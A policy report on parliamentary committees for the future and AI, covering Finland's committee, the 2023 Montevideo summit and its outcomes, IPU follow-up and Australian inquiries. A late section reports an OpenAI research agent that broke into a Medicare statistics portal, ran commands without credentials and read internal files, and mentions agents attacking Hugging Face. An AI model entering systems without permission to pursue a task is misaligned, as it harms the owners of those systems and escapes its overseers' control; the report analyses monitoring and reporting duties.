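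Uruguay's most direct reference to advanced AI is in Goni's speech to the IPU's 152nd Assembly. He said that new technologies were creating existential risks, and he singled out artificial general intelligence (AGI). He added that today's adults are the last analogue generation and have a duty to pass on human and democratic values, because a digital and artificial world may not keep them in mind. He proposed closer cooperation between committees for the future, but did not say how AGI would cause a catastrophe or what Uruguay should do about it at home.

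Iceland's committee held a seminar on the effects of AI and reviewed the government's AI action plan. The review was probably more useful, since members could comment on specific measures that ministers planned. Paraguay's committee has AI and cybersecurity in its remit. It gave an opinion on a bill to promote the digital economy and investigated data protection. Both are related to AI but do not deal with its main risks. In 2024 South Korea's National Assembly Futures Institute studied AI textbooks and the future of education.

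### Which risks came early and which came late

| Type of risk | Main work | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms | Finland on the power of algorithms (2018) and on biased and unreliable systems (2021); Chile on brain data | Early |
| Work and the economy | Finland's reply to the government's 2017 report on the future of work, then competitiveness and skills (2021) | Early, but with more attention to competitiveness than to job losses from AI |
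| Elections | Finland on deepfakes and fake people on social media (2021) | Early on manipulation; no separate work on elections |
| Misuse by attackers | Finland on back doors and manipulated training data (2021) | Early on attacks against AI systems; little on AI as a hacking tool |
| Loss of human control | Finland on careless systems that nobody understands (2021); Goni on AGI | Early on careless systems; late and very general on highly capable ones |

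The Finnish committee's security examples from 2021 are mostly about people attacking AI systems. In one, stickers on a stop sign make a car's software read it as a speed limit sign. In another, Twitter users got a friendly Microsoft chatbot to produce aggressive, racist messages in less than a day. The experts expected private individuals, as well as companies and states, to use AI in ways that were hard to predict, and they foresaw a growing need for cyber defence. But they gave no example of an attacker using AI to break into a computer network, which is now one of the main worries about advanced AI.

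One expert told the committee that the greatest threat was carelessly designed systems filling society, running on vague data and used by people who did not understand them. The expert said we would then live at the mercy of these systems, with nobody in control, and considered this a greater threat than machines much cleverer than people coming to rule our lives. The committee left out the remark about cleverer machines but repeated the rest of the warning almost word for word. It added that control might instead lie with the people who control the algorithms.

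This is a real form of loss of control, and the committee deserves credit for raising it in 2021. None of the studies or projects above was mainly about the other form, in which a very capable system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. A parliament that wants advice on that risk cannot simply reuse the work of an existing committee for the future.

### Ahead on conversation, behind on general-purpose AI

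The Finnish committee warned about machines that pass for people, and tried one out, about 19 months before ChatGPT made conversational AI familiar to the public.

The committee had several advantages. Its Radical Technologies method was meant to find world-changing technologies while politicians could still influence them. Linturi (2021) also applied the method to the UN's sustainable development goals in *Towards a better future*. The committee chose its own subjects, so it could study chatbots without waiting for a bill about them. Linturi was also an enthusiastic adviser to the committee who kept up with the latest systems and could show them to members.

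The committee's dependence on Linturi is also a weakness. He wrote it a statement about the GPT-3 experiment, gave evidence on the AI Act, contributed to the 2022 book and co-wrote the 2026 survey of technologies. If he misjudges a technology, the committee may well misjudge it too. Also, anyone who follows a hundred technologies for years will be right about some of them.

The committee underestimated general-purpose AI, even though it had just used an early example. In its statement on the AI Act, it reported that nobody could yet build a system that people could apply to many different problems. One expert said that each AI was a separate system that could learn only the task its developers taught it. That was already a poor description of GPT-3, which had discussed poverty and education with members while playing two characters. About a year later, people were using ChatGPT to write essays,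 letters and computer code. EU legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models, because the original proposal classified AI by purpose and these models have no single purpose.

Part of the explanation is probably how the committee divided up the subject. Its plan for consulting experts, *Tulevaisuusvaliokunnan asiantuntijasuunnitelma* (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta, 2021), assigned them separate topics, such as AI that observes, AI that moves, AI that converses and AI that creates. This was a sensible way to cover a broad field, but the committee could easily miss a system that could do several of these things. One expert did refer to a recent article that proposed a route to general intelligence through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but the committee gave it one sentence.

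The committee had most of the evidence it needed. The train data example was about a developer who could not know what others would do with a product, which is the basic difficulty in regulating general-purpose AI. The committee might have noticed the problem if it had asked its experts to apply the proposed risk groups to GPT-3. The Commission had far more staff and overlooked the same problem in its proposal.

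### Ordinary committees and technology assessment offices

By 2025, other Finnish committees were doing much of the practical work on AI. The Commerce Committee supported the bill to supplement the AI Act, with amendments, in *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 18/2025 vp* (Talousvaliokunta, 2025). The laws were supposed to take effect by 2 August 2025, but the government had submitted the bill too late for the spring session, so the committee recommended 1 January 2026 instead. It also examined the EU's plan to make Europe an "AI continent" in *Valiokunnan lausunto TaVL 35/2025 vp* (Talousvaliokunta, 2025), after hearing from officials and specialists in computing and business.

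The Employment and Equality Committee focused on AI and working life in its statement on the Government Report on the Future, *Valiokunnan lausunto TyVL 1/2026 vp* (Työelämä- ja tasa-arvovaliokunta, 2026). It covered companies' current use of AI, the skills people will need and the effects on equality. The statement went to the Committee for the Future, so an ordinary committee was advising the specialist futures committee about AI.

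The ordinary committees may not have been late. EU proposals usually go to several committees, so the Committee for the Future was probably not the only one to study the AI Act in 2021. It was most clearly ahead on technologies that no bill yet covered, as in the GPT-3 hearing. Once there was a bill, the Commerce Committee had the power to change it.

Technology assessment offices have tended to ask narrower questions. The UK Parliament's office published work in 2024 on AI in education and its effects on children and young people, according to the IPU. The Finnish committee had discussed education with GPT-3 three years earlier, but a member preparing for a debate on schools would probably find the British work more useful. Outside experts review the office's publications, and a board with members from both houses oversees it, which makes it harder for one adviser's enthusiasms to shape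 the results. But reading a briefing doesn't give members the experience of questioning an AI system themselves.

British members of parliament have also discussed AI safety without a committee for the future. On 10 December 2025 the independent member Iqbal Mohamed opened an AI safety debate in Westminster Hall, an alternative debating chamber for the House of Commons. According to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025), members cannot vote on the topic of such a debate, but a minister gives the final speech. Mohamed could therefore count on a reply from the government, whereas Finland's committee cannot when it publishes a technology study.

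## The Montevideo summit of 2023 and what became of its requests

Most parliaments that study AI are in countries where nobody develops the leading models. Their committees can identify risks, but the companies that concern them answer to other legislatures. Committees for the future have tried to deal with this by working together, mainly at world summits in Helsinki in 2022, Montevideo in 2023 and Santiago in 2025. At the Montevideo summit, whose theme was AI, participants made requests to parliaments, the IPU and the United Nations. Enough time has passed to see which requests led to action.

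The Parliament of Finland's Committee for the Future hosted the first summit on 12 and 13 October 2022. Thirteen committees took part, ten of them in person, and they spent most of the first day describing their work to each other. Canada, Poland and Thailand included AI among their themes for later meetings. Participants noticed that the Finnish survey had found no committee for the future in Africa, and that the most powerful countries did not seem to have one either. They wanted a common website but could not agree on who would pay for it or where to put it. They issued a Joint Statement, which the Finnish committee published with an account of the meeting. In it, they encouraged other parliaments to create such committees and agreed to meet every October. Each host could set its own agenda, and Uruguay offered to host the next summit.

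### Who went to Montevideo

Uruguay's parliament and the IPU held the second summit from 25 to 27 September 2023. They invited far more people than the Finns had. The concept note, the Parliament of Uruguay's *Trayendo el futuro al presente* (2023), opened the summit to members and staff of any national parliament, including those that had never done futures work but were interested in it. Each parliament could send up to four people.

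Delegates had to pay for their own flights and hotels, according to *II Cumbre Mundial de Comisiones del Futuro* (2023), a briefing for Mexican senators by the Centro de Estudios Internacionales Gilberto Bosques. This may have kept some poorer parliaments away. The EU-funded project INTER PARES helped members from Africa, Asia-Pacific and Eastern Europe to attend.

Published attendance figures differ. The outcome document, the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Second World Summit of the Committees of the Future 2023* (2023), gives over 300 participants from 70 parliaments. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy and helped with the summit, counted more than 200 parliamentarians from 70 countries (*Concludes the II World Summit of the Committees of the Future*, 2023). The two figures are compatible because the 300 include experts and practitioners. The lowest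 count, more than 150 parliamentarians from 50 parliaments, comes from a travel report by a member of Peru's Congress, *Informe del Congresista Ernesto Bustamante Donayre sobre su participación* (Bustamante Donayre, 2023). The report appears to follow an early draft of the outcome document, so its numbers may be estimates from before the summit.

Even by the Peruvian count, most of the parliaments present had no committee for the future, since only about ten existed. Inviting parliaments widely was a sensible way to recruit new ones, but it also meant that many of those who endorsed such committees in Montevideo had never worked in one.

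### Panels, companies and the session on AGI

The final programme, *II Cumbre Mundial de Comisiones de Futuros 2023* (2023), lists an opening ceremony with Uruguay's president, Luis Lacalle Pou, followed by two full days of panels and workshops. The IPU was also due to open a regional headquarters in Montevideo on the evening of the first full day.

The panel with AI companies took place on the morning of 26 September. The programme lists people from Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, the Latin American online marketplace Mercado Libre and the software firm Quanam, as well as Eduardo Mangarelli, an adviser to several software companies. It does not list OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, but The Federal's *AI in parliaments* (2023), an Indian press report, names Google and OpenAI among the companies that members could question. Those two companies may have joined after the organisers finished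 the programme, or the reporter may have used an outdated list.

If the programme is right, members discussed AGI without hearing from several of the companies that were trying hardest to build it. The speakers from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft worked in policy or legal affairs, so they could explain what their companies wanted from legislators but were probably not the best people to ask what the next models could do.

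A separate session that afternoon covered AGI. Jerome Glenn, who directs the Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, spoke about the forms AGI could take and the initial conditions, rules and guardrails it would need. Clem Bezold, founder of the Institute for Alternative Futures, spoke about anticipatory governance in the age of AI. The programme also lists Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a member of Saudi Arabia's Shura Council.

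Glenn and Bezold knew each other well. Bezold was on the Millennium Project's planning committee, according to The Millennium Project's *II World Summit of Parliamentary Committees of the Future* (2023). The moderator, Lydia Garrido Luzardo, chaired the network's Uruguayan branch and advised Uruguay's committee for the future. Shermon Cruz, chair of the Philippine branch, spoke the next day. Glenn had also given the keynote in Helsinki, where he argued that "zero-sum" rivalry between powers was preventing countries from solving global problems. One of the Montevideo workshops was to discuss moving from zero-sum geopolitics to synergy between nations and parliaments.

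There is nothing improper about this, since Glenn was one of the few people in 2023 who had thought much about how to govern AGI. But the summit seems to have taken its ideas about AGI largely from one network, much as the Finnish committee relied on Linturi for its knowledge of new technologies. A second speaker with a different view of how soon AGI might arrive would have helped members decide how much weight to give Glenn's.

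On 27 September the Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity gave the main speech on the future of democracy. He argued that AI taking over democracy is what he calls an epistemic impossibility, because limits on what such systems can know prevent them from doing the work of democratic politics. Daniel Zovatto, International IDEA's regional director for Latin America and the Caribbean, was much more worried. He said nobody knew how fast AI would progress, whether its growth had limits, or how to control a transition from AGI to superintelligence. He wanted a global agreement to avoid an existential risk.

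Innerarity and Zovatto were partly talking about different dangers. A machine that cannot make good political judgements could still break into a power grid or escape its developers' control, so Innerarity's argument, even if correct, is a weak answer to Zovatto's. They agreed that the remedy was effective global governance. Innerarity thought humanity should pursue it with all its energy, though he warned that the present fragmentation of technology was getting in the way.

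The same panel included Aino-Kaisa Pekonen, the chair of Finland's committee, and the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, who was there to speak about citizen participation and AI. The programme lists Dragoş Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two rapporteurs for the AI Act, in the afternoon. He was probably the most useful speaker for members with a bill to write, since negotiators were still working on the Act.

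Between the panels, participants met in groups of about 15 to 20 for three workshops. The first was on how AGI might affect society and democracy, and the second on the skills and tools parliaments need for anticipatory governance. The third was meant to produce recommendations for the final declaration, including proposals on AGI for the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024.

### What participants wrote about AGI

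The outcome document begins with a warning that AI may soon become fundamentally different and "could act autonomously to solve novel problems with novel strategies beyond human abilities". The participants called such AI artificial general intelligence or frontier AI, and added that many experts believed it possible within five years.

Frontier AI and AGI do not mean the same thing. Frontier AI usually means the most capable models of the day, which in September 2023 meant existing systems such as GPT-4. "Beyond human abilities" is also a higher standard than most definitions of AGI, which require a system only to match people at most intellectual work. A member who tried to put this description into a bill would have had trouble saying which systems the bill covered.

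The five-year claim is also difficult to test. The participants cited no survey and named no experts. They wrote "possible", a word that someone who put the chance at 5% could accept as readily as someone who put it at 80%. If AGI has not arrived by September 2028, that would not show that the claim was wrong, because AGI could still have been possible.

Still, the claim was a fair reason to start work. Five years is about one electoral term, and a parliament might want some preparation for AGI even if it doesn't think AGI is likely within that time.

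### What participants asked for

The general request was for a "paradigm shift" in which governments and parliaments try to anticipate the problems technologies cause instead of waiting for them. Participants thought existing, reactive methods could not manage the speed and risks of AI. They wanted lawmakers to study how AI might develop and be misused, and to create "regulatory buffers" in advance. They did not explain what a buffer was. One plausible reading is a duty that takes effect only when a warning sign appears, like those suggested earlier for the disability benefits bill.

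They then asked parliaments to consider setting up permanent committees for the future, with adequate resources and mandates. Permanence is important because temporary status caused trouble in Finland. But the request was only to "consider" such a committee, so a parliament can satisfy it by discussing the idea briefly and deciding against it.

The summit also asked parliaments to consider national AI strategies with rules for both "current narrow AI", meaning AI built for one kind of task, and future AGI. This division left out general-purpose models such as GPT-4, a gap that EU legislators were then trying to close in the AI Act.

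Participants thought an online, interactive world map of parliamentary action on AI would help parliaments learn from each other. It would show reports and draft regulations as well as laws, but they did not say who should build it. The map was the cheapest of their ideas and perhaps the most practical, since a member drafting a clause on deepfakes could see how other parliaments had worded theirs.

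The summit participants' most ambitious request was for a UN convention on AI. It would protect human rights and humanity's safety and security, and help countries use AI for the common good. They called on parliaments to develop it with the office of the UN Secretary-General and his envoy on technology.

P Wilson, an Indian member of parliament, had similar hopes. According to The Federal, he told the summit that AI experts were demanding a global framework like the nuclear arms treaties. But arms treaties usually limit things that inspectors can count, such as warheads and missiles. The participants did not say what a convention on AI would limit or how anyone would check compliance.

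Finally, they agreed that the summits should continue at least once a year, and noted Chile's offer to host the next one in 2024.

### How they drafted it, and whether it binds anyone

The third workshop ended at 17:45 on the last day. The groups' rapporteurs were to meet during a half-hour coffee break to share recommendations for the final document, and the closing plenary had less than an hour. Delegates from dozens of parliaments could not have negotiated the four-page text line by line in that time, so somebody must have prepared most of it beforehand.

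Bustamante Donayre's report helps to show what changed. Most of it matches the outcome document paragraph by paragraph, but several points are weaker or missing in his version. He could have weakened or cut them himself, but his different definition of AGI and lower attendance figures make it more likely that he was working from an earlier draft.

| Subject | Bustamante Donayre's version | Final outcome document |
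|---|---|---|
| Meaning of AGI | AI that could do any intellectual task a person can, and might make its own decisions | AI that could act autonomously to solve new problems in ways beyond human abilities |
| Timing of AGI | No date | Many experts believe it possible within five years |
| Committees for the future | Parliaments should consider setting them up | Parliaments should consider setting up permanent ones |
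| National AI strategies | Should include an anticipatory perspective | Should include rules for current narrow AI and future AGI |
| Sharing information | Platforms for exchange between parliaments | The same, plus an online world map |
| United Nations | The UN should design suitable processes and structures | Parliaments should work with UN officials on a convention |
| Later summits | No commitment | At least one a year |

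These changes improved the document, whoever made them, because without them it would contain almost nothing that anyone could check later. But if the changes came late, many delegates had little time to think about the five-year claim or the convention before they went home, and may have seen both as somebody else's ideas.

The Montevideo document has no legal force. No parliament voted on it, and a delegation of four cannot commit its parliament to anything. It also has no list of signatories, whereas the Joint Statement from Helsinki ends with the names of the 13 committees that took part, so a Finnish or Chilean member can be reminded of it.

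Members can still use a document like this by quoting it when they ask a minister for a policy, though whether they did so probably varied a great deal. Bustamante Donayre sent the recommendations to the president of Peru's Congress, as the rules on official travel required, but he did not suggest what Peru should do about them.

The summit's document is easy to confuse with the "Montevideo Declaration", a separate text that a later regional meeting produced. As a group, the parliamentarians at the 2023 summit had no part in the declaration.

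### Yearly summits became less frequent

Chile did host the third summit, but not until 13 and 14 January 2025, so there was none in 2024. The first two summits were less than a year apart, while the second and third were more than 15 months apart. Chile's Senate may have chosen January to coincide with Congreso Futuro, which was also held in January in 2023.

The Santiago summit had the broader theme of bringing the future into parliamentary work. Its outcome document, the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Third World Summit of the Committees of the Future* (2025), lists AI as one concern alongside nanotechnology, genetic modification and quantum computing. It does not mention AGI or a UN convention. It also does not mention Montevideo, so readers would not learn from it that an earlier summit had made requests or whether anyone had met them.

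In other respects, Santiago was an improvement. Montevideo's boldest requests depended on the UN or on unnamed others, whereas the parliamentarians in Santiago mostly listed things that a committee could propose at home and its parliament could do without waiting for another country. They wanted parliaments to oblige governments to report regularly on their medium- and long-term plans, which is close to the Finnish system. They also wanted parliaments to train members and staff in foresight, pay for non-partisan futures research in parliamentary research services, and make laws more flexibly so that they could be adapted as new evidence came in.

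The Santiago participants wanted the next summit to evaluate progress. They invited Kenya and Morocco, which had shown interest in hosting it, to send formal offers to the IPU. Either country would have been the summits' first African host and helped address the gap participants had noticed in Helsinki.

A fourth summit does not appear to have taken place by late 2026, and the IPU does not seem to have announced a host or a date. The calendar of future meetings in Inter-Parliamentary Union's *152nd IPU Assembly and related meetings* (2026), the record of its April 2026 assembly in Istanbul, lists no summit of committees for the future from May to September 2026. The Helsinki summit had ended with a confirmed host for the next one, and Montevideo with a firm offer to host. Santiago ended with an invitation to two parliaments to apply, which may be one reason the series stalled. Without a fourth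 summit, there is no obvious venue for the promised evaluation.

The World e-Parliament Conference, which the European Parliament and the IPU scheduled for 17 and 18 November 2026 in Brussels, is no substitute because it is about how parliaments use technology. The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament to host landmark e-parliament conference after 18-year hiatus* (2026) describes it as the tenth in its series. It brings together political leaders, senior staff and IT experts, and its theme is digital transformation.

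### Few new committees

The request for permanent committees seems to have had little effect so far. Paraguay's committee, the only addition to Koskimaa and Raunio's list by mid-2025, already existed before the Montevideo summit. Going by that list, no parliament had created a dedicated national body in response to the summit in the nearly two years after it.

It is early to call the request a failure, because such committees can take years to set up, as Finland's did. Some attending parliaments may also have strengthened ordinary committees, which the count does not include. Still, the Santiago participants lowered the target by speaking of establishing or strengthening committees for the future "or similar structures" and dropping the word "permanent".

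### The IPU took up AI through other channels

The participants in Montevideo asked the IPU to bring anticipatory governance into its existing structures and debates. The IPU has since done a lot on AI. In October 2024, its assembly in Geneva adopted a resolution on the impact of AI on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. The vote was unanimous, according to *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), a motion by the IPU's committee on democracy and human rights. Like the summit document, such a resolution does not bind national parliaments, but it carries more weight because the IPU's members adopt it under the organisation's own rules. The IPU's secretariat can then plan work around it.

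The next large meeting was in Kuala Lumpur from 28 to 30 November 2025, where more than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries adopted the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025). The *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* describes the event as the first of its kind internationally, although delegates from 70 parliaments had met to discuss AI in Montevideo two years earlier. The description could be defended on the grounds that Montevideo also covered futures work in general. But the *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* bases its recommendations on the IPU resolution and does not mention Montevideo or committees for the future.

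Their 13 recommendations are more detailed than Montevideo's. A parliament should assess its own readiness for AI, check whether its laws on privacy, discrimination and cybersecurity need strengthening, and find experts who can keep its committees up to date. Political parties should agree on rules for using AI in campaigns. Parliaments should also create or empower bodies to scrutinise AI's development, deployment and impact. A committee for the future could do that work, but so could a committee on technology or an AI subcommittee.

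The declaration also asks every parliament for a progress update by 1 June 2026 and the organisers for a status report by 1 August. The Montevideo summit set no such deadlines, which partly explains why it is so hard to find out what happened to its requests. A member who wants to know whether the declaration made a difference can ask the IPU for the status report and look up their own parliament's entry. In April 2026, six weeks before the first deadline, the IPU's committee on democracy and human rights urged members to implement the recommendations, but its motion did not mention the deadline.

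The IPU's Working Group on Science and Technology met in Istanbul in April 2026, with 11 members and guests from France and Uruguay. A. Read, an IPU consultant on AI policy, told them that current safeguards and tests could not reliably predict how AI would behave in the real world. The group was drafting an annex on AI ethics to the IPU's charter on science and technology. The draft covers human rights, transparency, accountability and the management of risks throughout a system's life, and the group planned to have it adopted at the next assembly, in Arusha, Tanzania, that October. Members acknowledged that they were finding it hard to turn the charter's principles into legislation.

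For the same assembly, the IPU planned workshops on military AI, AI and children's rights, and AI and the future of work, according to BGIPU, the IPU's British group. Members may soon have to vote on these specific subjects, but they are very different from the question that opened the Montevideo document: what to do about AI that can act beyond human abilities.

It is unclear how much of this can be credited to Montevideo. ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time of the summit, and AI would probably have reached the IPU's agenda anyway. The Santiago document, the Kuala Lumpur Declaration and the April 2026 motion all refer to the 2024 resolution, but none refers to Montevideo. The summit may have influenced people who later worked on the resolution, but finding out would require interviewing them.

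### Rules for present AI, but hardly any for AGI

More than 60 parliaments were active on AI by early 2026. This was a real but uneven response to the Montevideo summit's request for rules on present AI, though most of these parliaments would probably have acted without the summit. The IPU's committee conceded that many parliaments were struggling to keep up with the technology, which suggests that much of this activity has not yet led to workable law.

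The request for rules on future AGI has almost disappeared. The Santiago document, the Kuala Lumpur Declaration and the April 2026 motion do not mention AGI. Parliamentarians still seem worried about very capable AI, however. In Kuala Lumpur they wanted governments and companies to agree quickly on safety measures and on "red lines" that AI must not cross. The IPU has also listed an event called *Extreme risks from AI*, on the role of parliaments in setting limits.

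Red lines may well be a better basis for law than AGI. A legislator can ban a particular capability or use without first settling what general intelligence is, which the Montevideo participants had not done. But the Kuala Lumpur participants did not name any red lines, and until somebody does, a government can support the idea without giving anything up.

Goni, who chaired Uruguay's committee during the Montevideo summit, raised AGI again at the IPU's assembly in April 2026. AGI remains a subject at the IPU partly because one member keeps raising it. Several committees for the future began the same way, but this is weak support for a concern that was supposed to have the backing of 70 parliaments.

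### A tracker instead of a world map

The closest thing to the world map is the IPU's tracker of parliamentary action on AI. By June 2025 it covered 37 countries, about a fifth of the IPU's 184 member parliaments.

The IPU tracker is probably the clearest case of someone building roughly what the Montevideo summit asked for. A country missing from it may have done nothing, or its parliament may not have told the IPU what it did. This uncertainty matters to a researcher counting how many parliaments have acted, but less to a member of parliament who needs only a few good examples of clauses to borrow.

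Such a tool would also be more useful if it went beyond listing bills to show which ones passed, what opponents changed, and whether anyone enforces them. In Kuala Lumpur, participants proposed another shared platform that would use AI to help members and staff with casework, scrutiny and drafting. It would be much more expensive than a map and would raise awkward questions about whose model it ran on.

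### A UN dialogue instead of a convention

The UN has not adopted a convention on AI, and its members do not appear to have agreed to negotiate a general one. At the Summit of the Future in September 2024, they adopted the Global Digital Compact along with the Pact for the Future. In the compact, they decided to begin a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments can use the dialogue to compare policies and look for common ground, but it does not create obligations for them or for AI developers.

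Parliamentarians had hoped to influence this process, and International IDEA called the Montevideo document a key input for the Summit of the Future. But when parliamentarians met in Santiago four months after that summit, they welcomed what governments had agreed and did not repeat the request for a convention. Some parliamentarians did go to Geneva in July 2026. BGIPU's *IPU Activities & Conferences* (2026) shows members from Jordan and Romania at AI for Good, a separate summit held there around the same time.

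The Montevideo participants asked parliaments to develop a convention with the Secretary-General's staff, but neither group could do this, because governments negotiate conventions. Parliaments usually become involved at the end, when they approve ratification, and UN officials can assist negotiations but cannot start them. The participants would have had a better chance if each delegation had gone home and pressed its foreign minister to propose negotiations in the General Assembly. Even that might have failed, since the countries with leading AI developers have the most to lose from binding limits.

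The Council of Europe opened a narrower treaty, a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join it. Negotiations began before the Montevideo summit, so the convention was not a response to it. For a parliament that wants binding international rules soon, asking the government to sign and ratify this convention is more realistic than waiting for a UN treaty. However, its focus on human rights and democracy makes it a limited answer to the loss of control that Zovatto feared.

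### Requests and results

| Montevideo request | Result by late 2026 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Move from reaction to anticipation | Santiago participants repeated the aim and added practical steps | No agreed measure of progress, and no fourth summit to evaluate it |
| Permanent committees for the future | No new dedicated national body in the counts up to mid-2025 | Santiago participants accepted "similar structures" and dropped "permanent" |
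| Rules for present AI | IPU resolution in 2024; more than 60 parliaments active by early 2026 | Many parliaments lack the capacity to keep up |
| Rules for future AGI | Kuala Lumpur participants called for red lines | Nobody at the IPU meetings has specified the red lines |
| World map of parliamentary action on AI | IPU tracker, with 37 countries by June 2025 | About four-fifths of IPU members were missing at that date |
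| UN convention on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 | No binding UN rules and no apparent agreement to negotiate them |
| A summit at least once a year | Santiago in January 2025 | No summit in 2024, and apparently no host or date for a fourth |

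## Handling the risks of advanced AI in a parliament

A parliament can act on the risks of advanced AI without waiting for a UN convention. A committee for the future could choose a few questions, get regular evidence from independent experts and agree on warning signs that would require the government to report. It could then send its findings to the committee that writes the law, question developers after incidents and tell other parliaments what it learned. No committee for the future appears to have done all of this, but each step has a precedent, and ordinary committees set several of those precedents in 2026.

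### Ordinary committees did most of the work in 2026

In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Australia has no committee for the future, but at least four other parliamentary committees have taken up AI since 2024. Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), by a Senate select committee, recommended a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI that would explicitly cover general-purpose models. In 2025, the committee that audits public spending proposed a permanent statutory joint committee on AI and emerging technologies to oversee how these systems come into use, according to Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*. In May 2026, the Senate asked its environment and communications committee to examine AI and data centres, according to Parliament of Australia's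 *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026).

On 20 August 2026 the two houses set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) announced in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* that the opposition had proposed it and the government had agreed. According to *From patchwork to playbook*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, the mandate covered the economic, legal, security and social dimensions of AI. That is almost as broad as the remit of a committee for the future, but the members had just over three months to report, with a deadline of 30 November.

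A petition on the website of the campaign group GetUp complained that the public had only 16 working days to comment on 14 terms of reference. It suggested that the two major parties had already decided the findings. The petition offered no proof of that, but the timetable was tight.

Few parliaments have a committee for the future, so it is not surprising that ordinary committees did most of this work. They also deal with the relevant ministers and bills, so they are the obvious place to take an urgent problem.

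### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI gave a research question about medical spending to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. This account comes from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an Information Age timeline based on government documents.

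The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI dates the breach to 18 June, when it was early on 19 June in Australia. The company told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days later, and appeared before the joint committee on 6 October, 110 days after the breach. The table uses Australian dates, which make both intervals a day shorter.

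| Period in 2026 | Days | What happened | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 19 June | – | An old portal remained open to the internet | Checks on agencies' old systems |
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI apparently did not notice the breach for most or all of this time | Live monitoring of agents in training and tests |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI had an internal record but did not tell Australia | A reporting duty with a deadline |
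| 10 to 24 September | 14 | The government investigated, then told the public | A named contact point and a duty to inform parliament |
| 24 September to 6 October | 12 | The committee arranged a hearing | Very little |

On 30 April, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, had already warned that organisations with weak defences would be vulnerable to AI-enabled threats, and advised them to reduce their systems' exposure to untrusted networks. Soon afterwards, the Department of Home Affairs told agencies to replace or isolate old IT systems, according to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*. The Medicare portal was one of those systems, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* notes. If a committee for the future had published a scenario about AI and hacking that May, it would have repeated warnings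 that agencies had just received.

Earlier foresight might have done more, since a large agency can rarely replace a system in seven weeks. The advocacy group Good Ancestors argues in its submission *Horizon 2* that Australia's 2023 cyber strategy forecast the impact of AI but generally took a "watch and wait" approach. A committee could have asked in 2024 which agencies still had old systems open to the internet, and repeated the question every six months, though this is closer to ordinary oversight than to foresight. The committee would also have needed some luck to catch this case, because nobody had much reason to worry about a statistics portal.

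A reporting duty could have shortened the delay by at most 29 days, or about a third, assuming OpenAI learned of the breach around 12 August. The rest of the delay came before OpenAI knew of the breach, which it found only because it was reviewing old test and training runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a US platform for AI developers, in July. It has since started to monitor models in real time during training, and it told the New South Wales government about a later incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. No law required it to do this, so bad publicity can evidently do a lot. But publicity fades, and a law meant to prevent the whole delay would have to require monitoring as well as reporting.

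The definition of a reportable incident also matters. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The law defines this mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it probably would not have covered the Medicare breach, whose impact Services Australia rated as low. A duty to report whenever an AI system enters a computer system without permission would cover minor cases that may warn of worse ones.

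The law should also specify whom to notify. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

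Ordinary oversight might have helped sooner. Parliament created the joint committee eight days after the date of OpenAI's internal record and three weeks before the email. The attack on Hugging Face was public by then. If members had immediately written to every leading developer to ask whether its agents had entered any Australian system, OpenAI would have had to tell them, refuse to answer or mislead them. Such a letter takes little effort and could have saved up to three weeks.

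### Choose a few questions and keep asking them

Committees already choose the questions for their inquiries. Keeping the same short list for a whole electoral term is a proposal, and the list could look like this:

- Which public systems could an AI agent enter or alter without permission, and when will agencies fix them?
- Who must tell the government when a developer loses control of a system, and how soon?
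- Which public services would stop if a supplier withdrew its model?
- Which new capabilities would make the present law inadequate?

A committee for the future needs only the right to choose its own subjects for this. Committees that fail at it usually do so because they add questions until nobody has time to answer any of them properly. The joint committee ran a real risk of this with its 14 terms of reference.

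Some critics fear that attention to AGI will distract from harms that people suffer today. This is a fair concern because members' time is limited, but the first three questions are about systems that already exist. The Medicare breach was already a small case of the loss of control that people fear from more capable systems.

In Australia, copyright may have crowded out advanced AI. The joint committee's final report makes 46 recommendations. Judging by the references in *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, about eight concern copyright and training data, and about six concern the general framework and safeguards for the most capable models. Musicians and publishers have associations that will ask for a hearing, whereas most of the people whom a future loss of control would harm do not know that they would be affected. Reserving one hearing in four for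 advanced AI would be a simple way to guarantee the subject time without letting it crowd out others.

### Get evidence on a fixed schedule

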